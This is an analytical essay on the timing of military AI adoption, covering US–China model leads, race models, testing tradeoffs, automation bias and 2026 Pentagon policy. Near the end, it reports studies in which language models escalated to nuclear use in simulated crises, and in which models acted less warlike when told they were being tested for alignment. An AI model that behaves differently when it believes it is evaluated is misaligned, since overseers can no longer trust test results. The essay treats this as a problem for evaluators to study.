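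He also allowed that computing costs might keep most countries out, but wrote that running a program would take far less computing power than training it. This now looks too optimistic for frontier models, which need a great deal of computing power to run. At the same hearing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that one of his two big requests beyond the core research budget was for computing power to build an "AI arsenal". A rival with an equally good model but fewer chips could run fewer copies of it, so the American advantage may lie partly in hardware, which spreads more slowly than software.

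### Electricity as a precedent

People often compare AI to electricity. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) explores that comparison by studying how electricity changed armed forces from the late nineteenth century. It treats electricity as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has many uses across many industries, and delivers most of its benefits only after other technologies and organisations have changed around it. Electric motors supplied less than five per cent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919, but the full effect on productivity came in the 1920s, about half a century after the first industrial dynamo.

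Armed forces were also slow to adopt new technology. The Royal Navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, yet by 1914 only about half its battle fleet had director firing, in which one central trigger fires all the guns together. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Germany did not give its air force a complete set of radio equipment until 1938.

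Early observers also guessed wrong about what electricity would be good for, and many expected death rays. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who held many electrical patents and did as much as anyone to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Radio became one of electricity's most important uses. If AI is similar, a force that commits early to a particular use has a good chance of picking the wrong one.

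Russia's experience is the strongest evidence against a first-mover advantage. Russian forces pioneered electronic warfare in 1904 by jamming Japanese naval radio. Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. Its radio operators could not encrypt messages properly, so the Germans knew its marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 Russians. Ding and Dafoe blame Russia's weak civilian electrical industry. The country had no leading electrical company of its own, and the war cut off its imports of essential parts.

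To check whether Russia was bad at all new technology, they compared its submarines with Britain's. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones. The comparison helps, but a submarine fleet needs relatively few specialists, while electrification needs technical skill throughout the forces. A poor country could manage a submarine fleet and still fail at electrification, so it is hard to separate the effect of a weak electrical industry from that of general poverty.

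Ding and Dafoe reject Horowitz's suggestion that commercial technology would narrow the gaps between armed forces. They argue that buying one dynamo did not electrify an army, and that countries that start behind do not inevitably catch up. They expect the lasting advantage to go to forces that can draw on a broad civilian base of AI engineers, and they think Washington worries too much about access to a few star researchers. Their theory therefore predicts durable gains from AI but gives little reason to rush. It implies that a defence ministry that trained thousands of competent engineers over ten years would do better than one that got each new model a few months early.

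They suggested that if AI took as long as electricity, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They also cited evidence that the wait between a new technology and its benefits has been getting shorter. AI can also spread faster than electricity did because it reaches people over networks that already exist. Michael told the Senate hearing that 1.4 million of the Pentagon's three million staff had used GenAI.mil within a few months, compared with 80,000 users of AI tools before it. But staff can open a chatbot without the military reorganizing its work around AI, as factories were rebuilt around the dynamo.

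Some early uses of a technology can matter a great deal even if the wider transformation is slow. Within 20 years of the first naval radio, British radio intelligence in the First World War was tracking German ships and breaking German codes. One assessment that Ding and Dafoe quote ranks it as the most important single factor in defeating the U-boats. Most uses of AI may therefore be slow to produce benefits, even if one or two decide a campaign.

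### Whether this is an arms race

Senator Elissa Slotkin, the senior Democrat at the May hearing, compared competition in AI with the nuclear race and said that it mattered who got to the most capable AI first. The comparison suggests a finishing line, such as the first working bomb. Paul Scharre objects to this kind of comparison in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, where he quotes the researcher Heather Roff, who says the arms-race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". He argues that AI is not a weapon like a missile or a tank, and that most investment in it comes from private companies that are not making weapons. Counting that investment would make total spending much larger, but it would look even less like an arms race.

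Scharre's main test was spending, and American military AI failed it in 2020, when it received about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the hearing, said that the Pentagon's 2027 request would raise funding for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion. That would be nearly eight per cent of a budget the size of the one Scharre used. If Congress granted all of it, he could no longer argue that the sums are trivial, at least for autonomous weapons. But the group's work includes drones and defences against them as well as AI, and Congress may not grant the full request.

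The political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which Scharre uses, also requires at least two countries to raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time. The increases must come from pressure the countries put on each other, "not from domestic forces exogenous to this rivalry". One large American spending request does not show that either condition is met. If much of the money has domestic causes, the spending would not count as an arms race under Wallace's definition, however quickly it grows.

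The United States and China may not want the same thing. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not trying to achieve AGI. If he is right, China could consider itself successful even while American companies had the best model. But Chinese officials do care about being early. According to Horowitz, China's 2017 national AI strategy proposed to "build China's first mover advantage".

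Giving up the phrase would not remove the incentive to hurry. Horowitz expected security dilemmas either way, because states would fear a lead they could not close if AI spread slowly, and would feel they had to move quickly just to keep up if it spread fast. A state can still suffer by falling far enough behind, even though the phrase's critics are right that nobody wins by reaching a threshold first.

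### What a lead of months is worth

Michael told the Senate that the United States had a "6- to 12-month lead" over China, and that the lead had grown by a few months in the latest Commerce Department evaluation. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in May 2026 that a Commerce evaluation, possibly the same one, had found DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to a House committee, cited an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months, according to The Cipher Brief.

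These figures cover public models and date from May 2026 or earlier. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it has not released, so the real gap could be smaller or larger. Michael complained that Chinese companies train their models on rivals' answers. A company that does this can stay close behind the leader but will struggle to overtake it, which may be one reason the gap has lasted.

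Slotkin said that a lead of six to 12 months sounded like "both a little and a lot", and both descriptions have some merit. The Cipher Brief article calls the lead "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. If a headquarters needs three years to reorganise around AI, it hardly matters whether its rival gets an equivalent model in March or October. On this view, a government can take its time choosing a model and should put its effort into training and data.

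In the same article, Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for the security company Binary Defense, draws the opposite conclusion. Once models are good enough, he says, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, connects them to command systems and has access to operational data. A three-month gap can then disappear if the other side deploys AI faster, so a government that is slightly ahead risks losing its lead if it delays.

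Suppose American companies stay eight months ahead of Chinese companies. The model that American forces have in regular use trails the newest American model by however long the Pentagon takes to field it, while the model that Chinese forces use trails it by eight months plus their own delay. American forces' lead is therefore eight months, plus the Chinese delay, minus the American delay.

| American delay in fielding | Chinese delay in fielding | American lead in models actually in use |
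|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 18 months | 6 months | minus 4 months |
| 24 months | 36 months | 20 months |

In the second row, Chinese soldiers use better models than American soldiers do, even though American companies build better models than Chinese companies do. Cutting a month from the Pentagon's delay helps as much as adding a month to the companies' lead, and officials have far more control over the delay. This supports Estes, provided that newer models make a real difference to military work. If they do not, because last year's model writes a supply plan just as well, then the balance of power is much the same in all three rows, and the Cipher Brief article is right to dismiss the gap.

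Epoch AI's estimate also suggests that a lead of only months can persist for years. The gap between American and Chinese models has averaged seven months since 2023. Each model's advantage expires, but a newer model restores the lead. If this continues, the United States will have the better model whenever a crisis comes. The lead is therefore a good reason to shorten approvals permanently, but not to skip them for one model that will soon be out of date. How much shorter approvals need to be depends on how fast Chinese forces adopt AI, and only evidence such as Chinese procurement records can settle that.

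### Reasons to buy AI without a rival

Armed forces also adopt technology for reasons unrelated to the balance of power. Horowitz notes that rich countries with small populations or high wages, such as Australia and Canada, often struggle to recruit soldiers, so they want machines to replace them. Democracies want fewer casualties, and autocracies may prefer programs to people they do not trust. Some armed forces also imitate others. Horowitz cites research by Theo Farrell showing that the Irish Army, after independence, copied the form of stronger armies even where this did not suit it. A small force today might similarly buy a chatbot because the Pentagon has one.

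The strategic and domestic explanations predict different patterns of adoption. If rivalry drives adoption, spending should rise when the rival makes progress, go first to the uses that would matter most in a war against it, and slow if the rival falls behind. We should also see governments refuse to sell the rival anything that helps it catch up. If domestic motives drive adoption, purchases should follow budget calendars and the interests of suppliers and legislators. Agencies that face no foreign enemy should buy the same products at about the same time as agencies that do. Agencies should also adopt tools that threaten nobody's career before more useful tools that do.

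Some evidence fits the domestic account. Witnesses at the May hearing thanked Congress for giving them far more than they had asked for. The Army requested $2.48 billion for science and technology in fiscal 2026 and got over $4 billion. The Navy requested $2.55 billion and got $3.3 billion, and the Air Force received $830 million in what its witness called "congressional interest items". If those items came on top of the Air Force's request, Congress added about $3.1 billion to requests totalling $7.6 billion, or around 40 per cent. The money covers all kinds of research, and legislators may have thought the services were underestimating China. But a threat that the services themselves face does not explain very well why they asked for so much less than Congress gave them.

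Legislators can hold both motives at once. At the hearing, Ernst pressed Michael to protect biomanufacturing programmes, warning that China would otherwise get further ahead. She also mentioned that one of the pilot plants is in her home state, at Iowa State University, where she studied. Nothing suggests she was insincere about China, and her vote does not show which reason counted for more.

Chip sales to China are harder for the strategic account to explain. Slotkin asked why an administration that considered it vital to beat China was letting Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell to Chinese companies. She said the break with Anthropic was similarly puzzling. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told another Senate committee that export controls were important to preserving American advantages. Michael answered that older chips could keep Chinese developers dependent on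 American technology and discourage China from building its own, and that fewer chips were on offer than the 250,000 in the largest American data centre. This argument is strategic, but it is also very convenient for Nvidia, whose chief executive joined Trump's delegation to Beijing that month. The Cipher Brief reports that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the chips but had received none, because the Chinese government was steering them towards domestic suppliers, as the strategic account predicts.

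The order in which the military adopts tools is mixed evidence that bureaucratic interests drive adoption. Horowitz observed that Project Maven was easy to accept because software that sorts drone video takes nothing from high-status officers. By contrast, the US military did not fund production of the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from carriers and land on them by itself. Instead, the Navy bought a refuelling drone to support crewed jets. That choice fits the idea that pilots defend their position, and it shows that bureaucratic interests can slow adoption as well as speed it up. The proposed $55 billion for autonomous warfare does not fit that idea, since it would pay for machines that could displace crewed ones. Rivalry and recent wars explain that request better than bureaucratic interests do.

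Budget-seeking is harder to test. Michael now oversees the CDAO, the research agency DARPA and several other offices that he consolidated, and he asked for about $1 billion more in core research funds. An official who wanted more money and authority would do this, but so would one who sincerely feared China. He also cut the Pentagon's list of critical technologies from 14 to six, which looks less like empire-building, although it concentrated money on his own priorities.

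The Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, reports civilian AI adoption of 61 per cent in Singapore, 54 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 28 per cent in the United States, which ranked 24th. Military competition with China cannot explain this pattern. Defence offices surely use some of their AI for the same reasons banks and law firms do, so the number of people using a general office tool is weak evidence of rivalry.

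### Suppliers that the state does not control

If suppliers were driving adoption, they should at least be making money from it. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation has found that defence start-ups draw less than one per cent of the Pentagon's contract dollars. Their investors hope for much more, which gives the firms a strong reason to talk up the threat. Judging by that figure, though, they have had limited success, and most of the money still goes to established contractors, many of whom would lose business if cheap drones replaced expensive aircraft.

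The companies that build frontier models depend on defence even less. Michael said that American AI and cloud companies would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years. Even if the Pentagon paid the full $800 million allowed under the four 2025 agreements, that would cover only 0.4 per cent of $200 billion. Classified contracts and sales through cloud providers would add something, but defence revenue on this scale cannot be the main reason these companies build powerful models.

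AI companies may still care about selling to the Pentagon. A government that relies on a company's model has a reason to treat the company well when it decides on export rules, electricity and regulation. A classified contract may also reassure banks and hospitals that a product is secure. And a supplier can shape demand by advising its customer, as the four agreements provide. Small direct sales can therefore come with a lot of influence.

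Officials have good reasons to pursue AI companies whatever the companies want. Slotkin contrasted AI with the atomic bomb, which the government paid for and developed itself. Today private companies do the leading work on AI, and the Pentagon has to manage its relations with them without controlling what they do. Michael said that the Pentagon had only one such partnership on classified networks when he took office, and that he went out and signed seven. A department that discovers it depends on a single supplier will look for others even if none approach it.

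Events in September 2026 also suggest that the pressure to move quickly does not come only from suppliers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve AI models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed calls to slow down. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, the Pentagon's Cameron Stanley objected, calling unilateral disarmament "the wrong approach" and saying he wanted to harness the companies' commercial dominance. However, slower development would not necessarily reduce the companies' sales, and it might protect established companies from newer competitors.

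State demand and commercial interest are often part of the same argument. When Slotkin asked why it was important to beat China, Michael cited the danger of cyber attacks, new weapons and espionage, and said this was partly why the administration's plan to strengthen American AI companies mattered. If the country's security depends on those companies, helping them is a security policy, and an official who believes this will make arguments much like those of their lobbyists. But the help comes with conditions. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael has since threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, which suggests that the companies were not already offering everything he wanted.

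## The case for waiting

An officer can believe that AI will bring a large and lasting advantage and still want to field it later than a rival does. The officer may fear that the system will fail or act at the wrong moment, and that the force will find this out in a war. Many people also object morally to letting machines help decide whom to kill, but even a general who does not care about those objections would have reasons to wait.

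### Military reasons for caution

Nuclear weapons pose what is known as the "always/never dilemma". A weapon must always work when someone with authority orders its use, and never otherwise. These demands conflict because an extra lock that prevents an accidental launch can also jam when the order is real. Paul Scharre, who discussed the dilemma with Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, is most concerned about AI in nuclear command, but a milder version applies to ordinary weapons. A drone that holds fire whenever it is unsure is useless, and one that attacks anything shaped like a tank will eventually hit its own side's tanks.

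In 1983 a screen in a Soviet bunker falsely showed that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Protocol required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report this to his superiors, who would almost certainly have retaliated. He didn't report it, because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and he had a "funny feeling" about the warning.

Scharre asks what an AI would have done in Petrov's place, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out beforehand. Engineers can check an image classifier's labels against the images and test a self-driving car on real roads, but they have no data from a real surprise nuclear attack with which to test a warning system. If the system estimated a 70 per cent chance of an attack, its operators could not tell whether such estimates were reliable, and any explanation it gave might not match how it had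 reached the number. Survival depends on caution because an error could start a war within minutes.

Commanders also answer for errors in a way that suppliers do not. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that commanders should remain responsible for decisions influenced by AI, and that doctrine should prevent faster decisions from obscuring who is accountable. Both work at the Pentagon's National Defense University and broadly support adoption. They also point out that AI filters the information that reaches a commander and shapes the options presented. A commander could therefore face an inquiry over a choice that software had already narrowed, which is a good reason to learn how the software behaves before relying on it.

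A hasty choice is hard to undo on a classified network. Security officials have to approve the replacement, and cleared engineers have to connect it to the data and tools that staff use. It is difficult to estimate from outside how much work this takes, but Central Command's reported use of Claude after the order to drop it suggests that a headquarters cannot switch models immediately. Early adoption also gives an enemy more time to study the system. Annett and Giordano warn that adversaries could do damage without an armed attack by corrupting the data a model relies on or manipulating the model itself.

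Some of this caution may be self-interest. Cavalry officers were not keen on tanks, and an officer whose job AI threatens can always ask for more tests to delay adoption. The two motives should look different over time, since an officer worried about reliability should become less cautious when the tests go well. Scharre explains military conservatism more charitably, arguing that forces never really know what works until they fight.

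### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of how rivalry erodes caution. They designed it for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but say it also fits other technology races in which the winner gains a great deal.

In the model, n teams compete to build AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, and when e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad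 as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

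s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra rivals make teams more reckless because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it loses less by being careless. The gain from cutting a corner stays the same.

The table applies the model's formulas to a case with maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, so the greatest possible skill gives a team twice the advantage it could get by abandoning every precaution.

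| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Adding rivals makes disaster more likely in every row of the table. At least with two teams, disaster also becomes more likely when the teams know more about where they stand. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have a chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete.

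Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both results. When each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra rivals can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. When enmity is low and cutting corners helps a team a lot, the race can be safer if teams know each other's skill as well as their own. With two teams, e at 0.2 and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 35 per cent if they know each other's skill and 72 per cent if each knows only its own. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own.

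In a more recent volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell what their rivals have, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage instead sees speed itself as the danger, since rivalry is already making companies cut corners on safety and security. Kreps and the 2013 model may both be right, because she is concerned with a state misreading its rival and attacking, while the model covers a failure of the winner's own AI. Publishing a test score could make such an attack less likely and an AI failure more likely.

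The model only partly fits armed forces. They are not racing to a single finish, and a faulty targeting tool mostly hurts the people near it, whereas a disaster in the model harms every team equally. A force that would not suffer from its rival's accident has less reason to rush to stop the rival from winning, so it should be more careful than the model predicts. But enmity between armed forces can be close to its maximum, which would make them less careful. I trust the model's claim that a close rival discourages precautions more than I trust any of its percentages.

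### How long to test

In the earlier two-state game, the expected harm from accidents was fixed, but a force can reduce it by testing for longer. Suppose a new tool fielded today has an 8 per cent chance of serious failure, and every three months of testing halves that chance. A failure does 100 units of harm, on whatever scale the force uses to count lives, equipment and lost battles. Each month of delay also does some harm, because the force goes without the tool. The force wants to minimise the total expected harm from failure and delay.

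| Months of testing | Expected cost of failure | Total if delay costs 0.5 a month | Total if delay costs 1 a month | Total if delay costs 1.5 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | **8** |
| 3 | 4 | 5.5 | **7** | 8.5 |
| 6 | 2 | **5** | 8 | 11 |
| 9 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 14.5 |

If delay costs 0.5 a month, the force should field the tool after six months. At 1 a month it should field it after three, and at 1.5 it should field it at once. (The last answer assumes that testing comes in three-month blocks. If the force could stop whenever it liked, it would test for a little under a month.)

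Rivalry shortens testing because a month without the tool is worse if the enemy might have it. The tool is the same in all three cases, but the force accepts a 2 per cent chance of failure in the first, 4 per cent in the second and 8 per cent in the third. Because no one has behaved irrationally or broken a rule, appeals to be responsible may do little to slow a force that believes its rival is close.

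The harm a failure would do matters just as much. If a failure would do 400 units of harm, perhaps because it could widen a war, six months of testing is best even when each month of delay does 1.5 units. If it would do 10, as it might for a program that sorts supply requests, the force should field the tool immediately even when delay does little harm. A blanket policy of speed or caution will therefore be wrong for many of the things a defence ministry buys.

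The argument for waiting also depends on testing that finds faults. For an attack-warning system, another three months in the laboratory might teach engineers almost nothing about the case that matters. Delay would then have drawbacks and no benefit, and the sensible choices would be to leave the system out or to keep someone like Petrov with the authority to judge its warnings false.

### How far people trust a machine's advice

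Armed forces often say that a human will check the machine. That helps only if people notice when the machine is wrong, and psychologists have long worried about automation bias, undue trust in a machine's advice. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that is right.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only city dwellers. In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin recruited 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

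Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by looking at the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft obscured and only seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they received advice after giving an answer and could follow or ignore it. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

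In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8 per cent of the time and civilians 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

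The rejection rates were almost the same, at 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. I doubt that these rates reflect a great deal of stubbornness. The number of trials is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the figures probably include many people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues say their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

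The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6 per cent after advice from one still in testing. Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. The civilians barely reacted to either factor. This is encouraging, but it means trained officers rely on the label. If officials in a hurried programme call a system well tested when it is not, those officers will trust it too much.

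The experiment had much lower stakes than war, since wrong answers put no lives at risk and the cadets' reward for taking part was 0.1 per cent of their course marks. It also does not show that military training caused the difference between cadets and civilians, because the cadets knew more about AI and took the survey three years later. The experiment could not measure what happens when a machine gives no warning and people fail to notice a threat. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors with automation that is consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies, so human checking may get worse as the tools improve.

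### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have run crisis simulations with language models as the only players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then chose from about 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and their choice did not have to match what they had announced. Random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the one the player had chosen.

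At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for battlefield targets, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, though in two of these an accident made GPT-5.2's action more severe than the one it had chosen. No model picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. Payne concludes that testers should vary the time pressure, because a model that seems restrained without a deadline may not be restrained with one. This matters for military use because commanders want AI most when they have little time.

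The game's rules explain some of the violence. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so a player trying to win had a strong reason to escalate. The games show that models will follow such an incentive across the nuclear threshold, which is worrying. But they are weaker evidence of what the models would recommend where escalation brings no automatic reward. The 21 games also differed in scenario and time limit, so Payne could not completely separate the effects of the two.

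Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think the alarm about such results is excessive. They adapted an earlier wargame, in which a model plays eight countries over 14 simulated days, and ran it with a small model, Mistral-7B. Making the model's output less random cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling it to consider de-escalating before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. They argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature when such simple fixes work so well.

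The study tested only one model, and it measured how much the countries escalated, not whether they achieved their aims. A military staff wants good advice, which is sometimes to escalate. Also, if adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 can more than halve escalation, a careless phrase from a staff officer might increase it.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, shows that one added sentence can make language models less willing to start a war. He asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness from 0 to 100. He varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and ran all 32 combinations ten times with each model. He then repeated the experiment with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell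 for every model. The most influential fact also changed, from the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence to civilian victims for 12 of them with it.

The possibility that a model behaves differently under test is a problem for people who want to wait as well as for people who want to hurry. Longer testing makes a tool safer only if the tool behaves in the field as it did in the test. If a model acts more gently when it detects signs that it is being examined, some of the improvement testers record over six months may not be real, and the force will have delayed adoption without gaining the safety it expected.

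These simulations don't show what a real staff would do, because in each of them the model's choice takes effect at once. In a headquarters, a model would produce a draft that officers and lawyers could dispute and a commander could reject. They might catch a reckless suggestion, or they might trust it too much because it arrives quickly and reads well. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes systematic comparisons between models and people in realistic crisis simulations as scarce. Payne cites one from 2024 in which models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

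The West Point study did not place its participants in a crisis, and the crisis simulations had no human participants. The most useful experiment would put teams of serving officers under time pressure and give them a model that is sometimes badly wrong. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams as a next step.

### What early adopters say in reply

Delaying adoption can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. An early adopter can fairly say that critics count the deaths a machine causes and overlook those it would have prevented. In the timing example, these deaths are part of the harm caused by delay, which may be very great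 for a country already at war.

Elbaum and Panter argue that American officials already use language models for planning and will continue to, so explaining how to do it well achieves more than warning against it. If they are right, a ministry that decides to wait may find that its staff use the models anyway, without supervision.

The strongest reply is that a force learns faster by using a tool than by testing it in a laboratory. In the timing example, when delay costs 1 a month, the best plan is three months of laboratory testing, at a total cost of 7. Suppose the force instead gives the tool to one unit for those three months, where a failure would cost only 10. Suppose also that real use halves the chance of failure every month, three times as fast as laboratory testing. The chance then falls to 1 per cent by the time everyone else gets the tool. The expected cost is 4.8, made up of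 0.8 for a failure in the trial, 3 for making the rest of the force wait and 1 for a failure afterwards. That is less than the 7 for laboratory testing or the 8 for fielding the tool everywhere at once.

This works for a supply plan, where a failure in one unit does little harm and people soon notice it. It works much less well for a tool that picks targets, because investigators may take months to establish whom a strike killed, and by then the force may have used the tool thousands of times.

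## What the United States has ordered and funded

People who want to adopt AI early and people who want to wait disagree about how much harm each month of delay does. The American government favors adopting early. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that "speed wins", and in June President Trump told every national security agency to get the newest models to its staff "without delay". Such statements are easy to make, so orders and funding are better evidence of the government's commitment. The orders are specific, and a few are demanding, but most of the funding is still a request that Congress has not granted.

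### The January 2026 memo

On 9 January, Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo telling every part of the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). Much of the memo is exhortation, but parts set deadlines and name the people who must meet them.

It begins with seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Three are for fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to help with everything from campaign plans to single strikes. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two are for intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn knowledge of an enemy's technology into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant is meant to make deterrence more active and its results easier to interpret. The last two are for office work. GenAI.mil is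 the portal for commercial models, and Enterprise Agents will produce a playbook for building agents.

Each project has a single leader, who reports every month to the deputy secretary and to the under secretary for research and engineering. A real user had to demonstrate a first version within six months, by 9 July. Every service, command and agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow soon after.

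The seven projects vary in ambition. GenAI.mil had opened the month before, so listing it added no new commitment. Open Arsenal's target is so far from normal practice that almost any result would count as progress. An initial demonstration is also a fairly easy goal, since many prototypes work briefly but are never used at a headquarters.

The buying rule is more demanding. Hegseth told the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to get the latest models to military users within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models in future. A company with a cheaper model can now lose to one that updates faster. Cutting the Pentagon's delay in fielding from 18 months to one would add 17 months to the American lead over China in models in use. That is about twice the lead American companies have over Chinese ones, if that lead is about eight months. The rule applies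 to every future model, but it covers only access, so a headquarters could receive each new model on time without changing how it plans.

Hegseth also wanted speed measured, so the CDAO must track how quickly each of the seven projects delivers and how long it takes to improve what it has delivered. These figures go into the monthly reports. The CDAO ranks the follow-on projects by speed and impact. Decisions about which tools to fund or drop will depend mainly on how much people use them and what they contribute to the mission. Tying funding to use is sensible, but a commander who wants to keep a tool can inflate the figures by ordering everyone to log in daily. Impact is harder to fake but also much harder to measure, so speed and log-ins will probably count for more than they should.

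Under the memo, the Pentagon's cost-assessment office will also review the funding of any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems. Commanders care a great deal about exercise money, so they will probably comply in some form, but compliance could be minimal, such as adding a chatbot that nobody uses.

Other orders remove obstacles. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, possibly including some testing requirements. Officials who refuse the CDAO's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days.

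Hegseth gave no total cost for all this. He planned to draw on existing programmes, on a reserve withheld from other budgets, and on money from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the reconciliation act that Congress passed in 2025.

### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced Biden's memorandum of 2024 and has four "pillars", two of which, adoption and adaptation, concern speed and buying. (The others cover reliability, control over suppliers and civil liberties.)

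Adoption requires agencies to identify missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and work closely enough with companies to make frontier models broadly available to staff. For adaptation, agencies should start with commercial or open-source technology from both large and small suppliers. They may customise a product or build their own where security or the mission rules out the commercial version, and they should share the result with other agencies where possible.

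Adapting existing products is cheap and quick, but a rival can start from similar ones, so any lasting gain would have to come from the customising, the data and the training.

Trump also ordered agencies to revise their buying procedures so they can quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers. He wanted to close the gap between "what is available to the public and to our national security workforce". That gap is between officials and American civilians, and doesn't involve China. An analyst whose software is worse at work than at home has a reason to want better software whatever China does, so this part of the order fits the domestic explanation for buying AI at least as well as the strategic one.

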